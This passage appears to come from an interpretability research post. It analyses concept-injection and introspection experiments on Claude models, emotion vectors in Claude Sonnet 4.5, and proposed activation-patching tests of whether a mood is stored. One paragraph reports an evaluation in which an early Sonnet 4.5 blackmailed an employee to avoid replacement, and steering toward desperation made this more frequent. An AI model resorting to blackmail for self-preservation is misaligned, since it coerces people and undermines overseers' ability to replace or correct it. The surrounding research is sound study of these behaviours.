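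The experiment used 50 pairs of sentence and forced word, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer called the word an accident. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Injecting a random concept tests whether any disturbance makes the model accept the word. When comparing models, Lindsey measured the drop in "accident" answers against either this control or the runs without injection, whichever had fewer such answers.
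- Injecting the right concept only after the forced word, in the message that asks about it, did not have a similar effect. The concept has to be present before the word.
- Asking the model to copy out the original sentence checks that the injection hasn't overwritten its record of the text.

The drop was significant in a range of layers and largest slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Many models showed some effect, but it was greatest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The scoring somewhat favours the hypothesis, because an answer that claimed the word and then retracted the claim did not count as calling it an accident.

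The result shows that the answer depends on activations at earlier positions and not only on the tokens there. It is less clear whether those activations hold an intention. The "bread" vector may make the earlier passage seem related to bread, so a model that worked out afresh what it would have said would find "bread" a likely reply. The copying control shows that the model can still recover the words of the sentence, but it doesn't show that the model associates them with the same things as before.

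The injected vector comes from a different kind of prompt and may create a state that ordinary text never produces, so it would help to take activations from an ordinary run instead. Suppose the same instruction follows two sentences, only one of which suggests the word "bread". The researcher could copy only the instruction's vectors from the run with that sentence into the other run, force the reply "bread", and ask the question. If the model then accepted the word, the instruction tokens would hold an intended reply that the model had formed by itself.

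A related test in the same work shows that reports about injected states can be unreliable. Researchers tell the model that they may inject a thought, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports no false positives, and attributes the ability to post-training.

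Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test in large open models. These models could detect that something was unusual without reliably naming the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. Such a general signal could not by itself explain why a model accepts the one word that matches the injection, so the random-concept control matters in the forced-word test. The forced-word test worked best at a different layer from the detection test, which peaked about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Lindsey concludes that the two tests rely on different mechanisms.

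### Emotion vectors follow the current token

In a conversation, the relevant state may last for many messages. A user who starts out upset may still be upset ten messages later, and a model writing a character has to keep the character's mood consistent. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

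They asked the model to write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion. How closely the model's activations at a token match a vector indicates how active that emotion is there.

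The active emotions change with the speaker. For prompts in which the user's mood differed from that of a suitable reply, the activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the colon just before the reply. When the user was frantic, the "calm" vector was almost inactive on the user's words but active on the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, and don't persistently track the mood of any one character.

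They also trained a different probe to look for a lasting state. Its training data included dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. The probe scored between 39% and 83% on new examples of the same kinds, compared with 6.7% for chance among 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

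Sofroniew and colleagues point out that, despite this failure, the model could still keep track of a mood by storing it at earlier tokens and re-reading it when needed. They suggest that any lasting state is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

Some of their results are consistent with the model storing a person's emotion and retrieving it later. In 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions and a later sentence referred to each of them again. At the later reference, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and became active in later ones. The same pattern would appear whether the model retrieved a stored judgement about the person or read the original emotion word again.

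Prompts that share an ending raise the same problem. In one pair, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then describes the same anniversary party. Over the shared words, early layers showed little difference between the two prompts, while late layers showed a difference that was largest at "throwing" and persisted at a low level. At the colon before the reply, the "happy" vector was clearly more active in the "good" version. The model may carry the mood forward from each shared word to the next, or it may rebuild it at each word by attending to "hard" or "good".

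One experiment does intervene at earlier positions. The model had to choose between two activities, and the researchers added an emotion vector only at the words describing certain activities. They converted the model's choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the edited activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. The model made its choice later in the prompt, so the choice depended on what the edited positions held. This shows that later tokens can use an emotion stored with a description, but not that the model keeps a character's mood over a conversation.

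The steering experiments on misbehaviour are less useful for this purpose. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an employee to avoid replacement, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate substantially, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. But the researchers applied the vectors at every step of the evaluation, so the model didn't have to carry the emotion from one step to the next.

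### A test for a stored mood

Two prompts from the same study would suit a patching experiment because they differ in one digit. A user writes that they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the second of which is dangerous, and asks for help getting more. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active in the 8,000 mg version, especially at the colon before the reply.

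A researcher could copy activations, including the keys and values, from the 8,000 mg run into the 1,000 mg run at every layer. The keys and values are simple to patch because the prompts have the same length and every token keeps its position. The researcher would leave the colon unpatched, as in a suffix patch.

| Replaced in the 1,000 mg run | Reply if the colon judges the dose again | Reply if the colon reads a stored judgement |
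|---|---|---|
| The words after the digit | Relaxed | Alarmed |
| The digit only, with the later words held at their original values | Alarmed | Relaxed |
| Both | Alarmed | Alarmed |

Even if the first patch produced alarm, the words after the digit might hold only a copy of the 8. The researcher could check by asking how much the user had taken. If the model answered 1,000 mg but still replied with alarm, the patch would have transferred the judgement without changing the model's record of the dose. If only the third patch worked, swapping donor and recipient would show whether either source alone is enough, as in the either-or circuit described earlier.

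To test for a lasting mood, the researcher would put several neutral messages between the Tylenol message and the final request, and patch only those messages. An alarmed reply would mean that the neutral messages carry the alarm even where the emotion vectors show little activity. If the reply stayed relaxed, the researcher could instead patch the Tylenol message, except for the digit, to see whether the model retrieves a judgement stored there. The researcher could then add a message from the user saying the dose was a typo, to test whether the model updates the stored alarm, as in the inheritance test for a running total.
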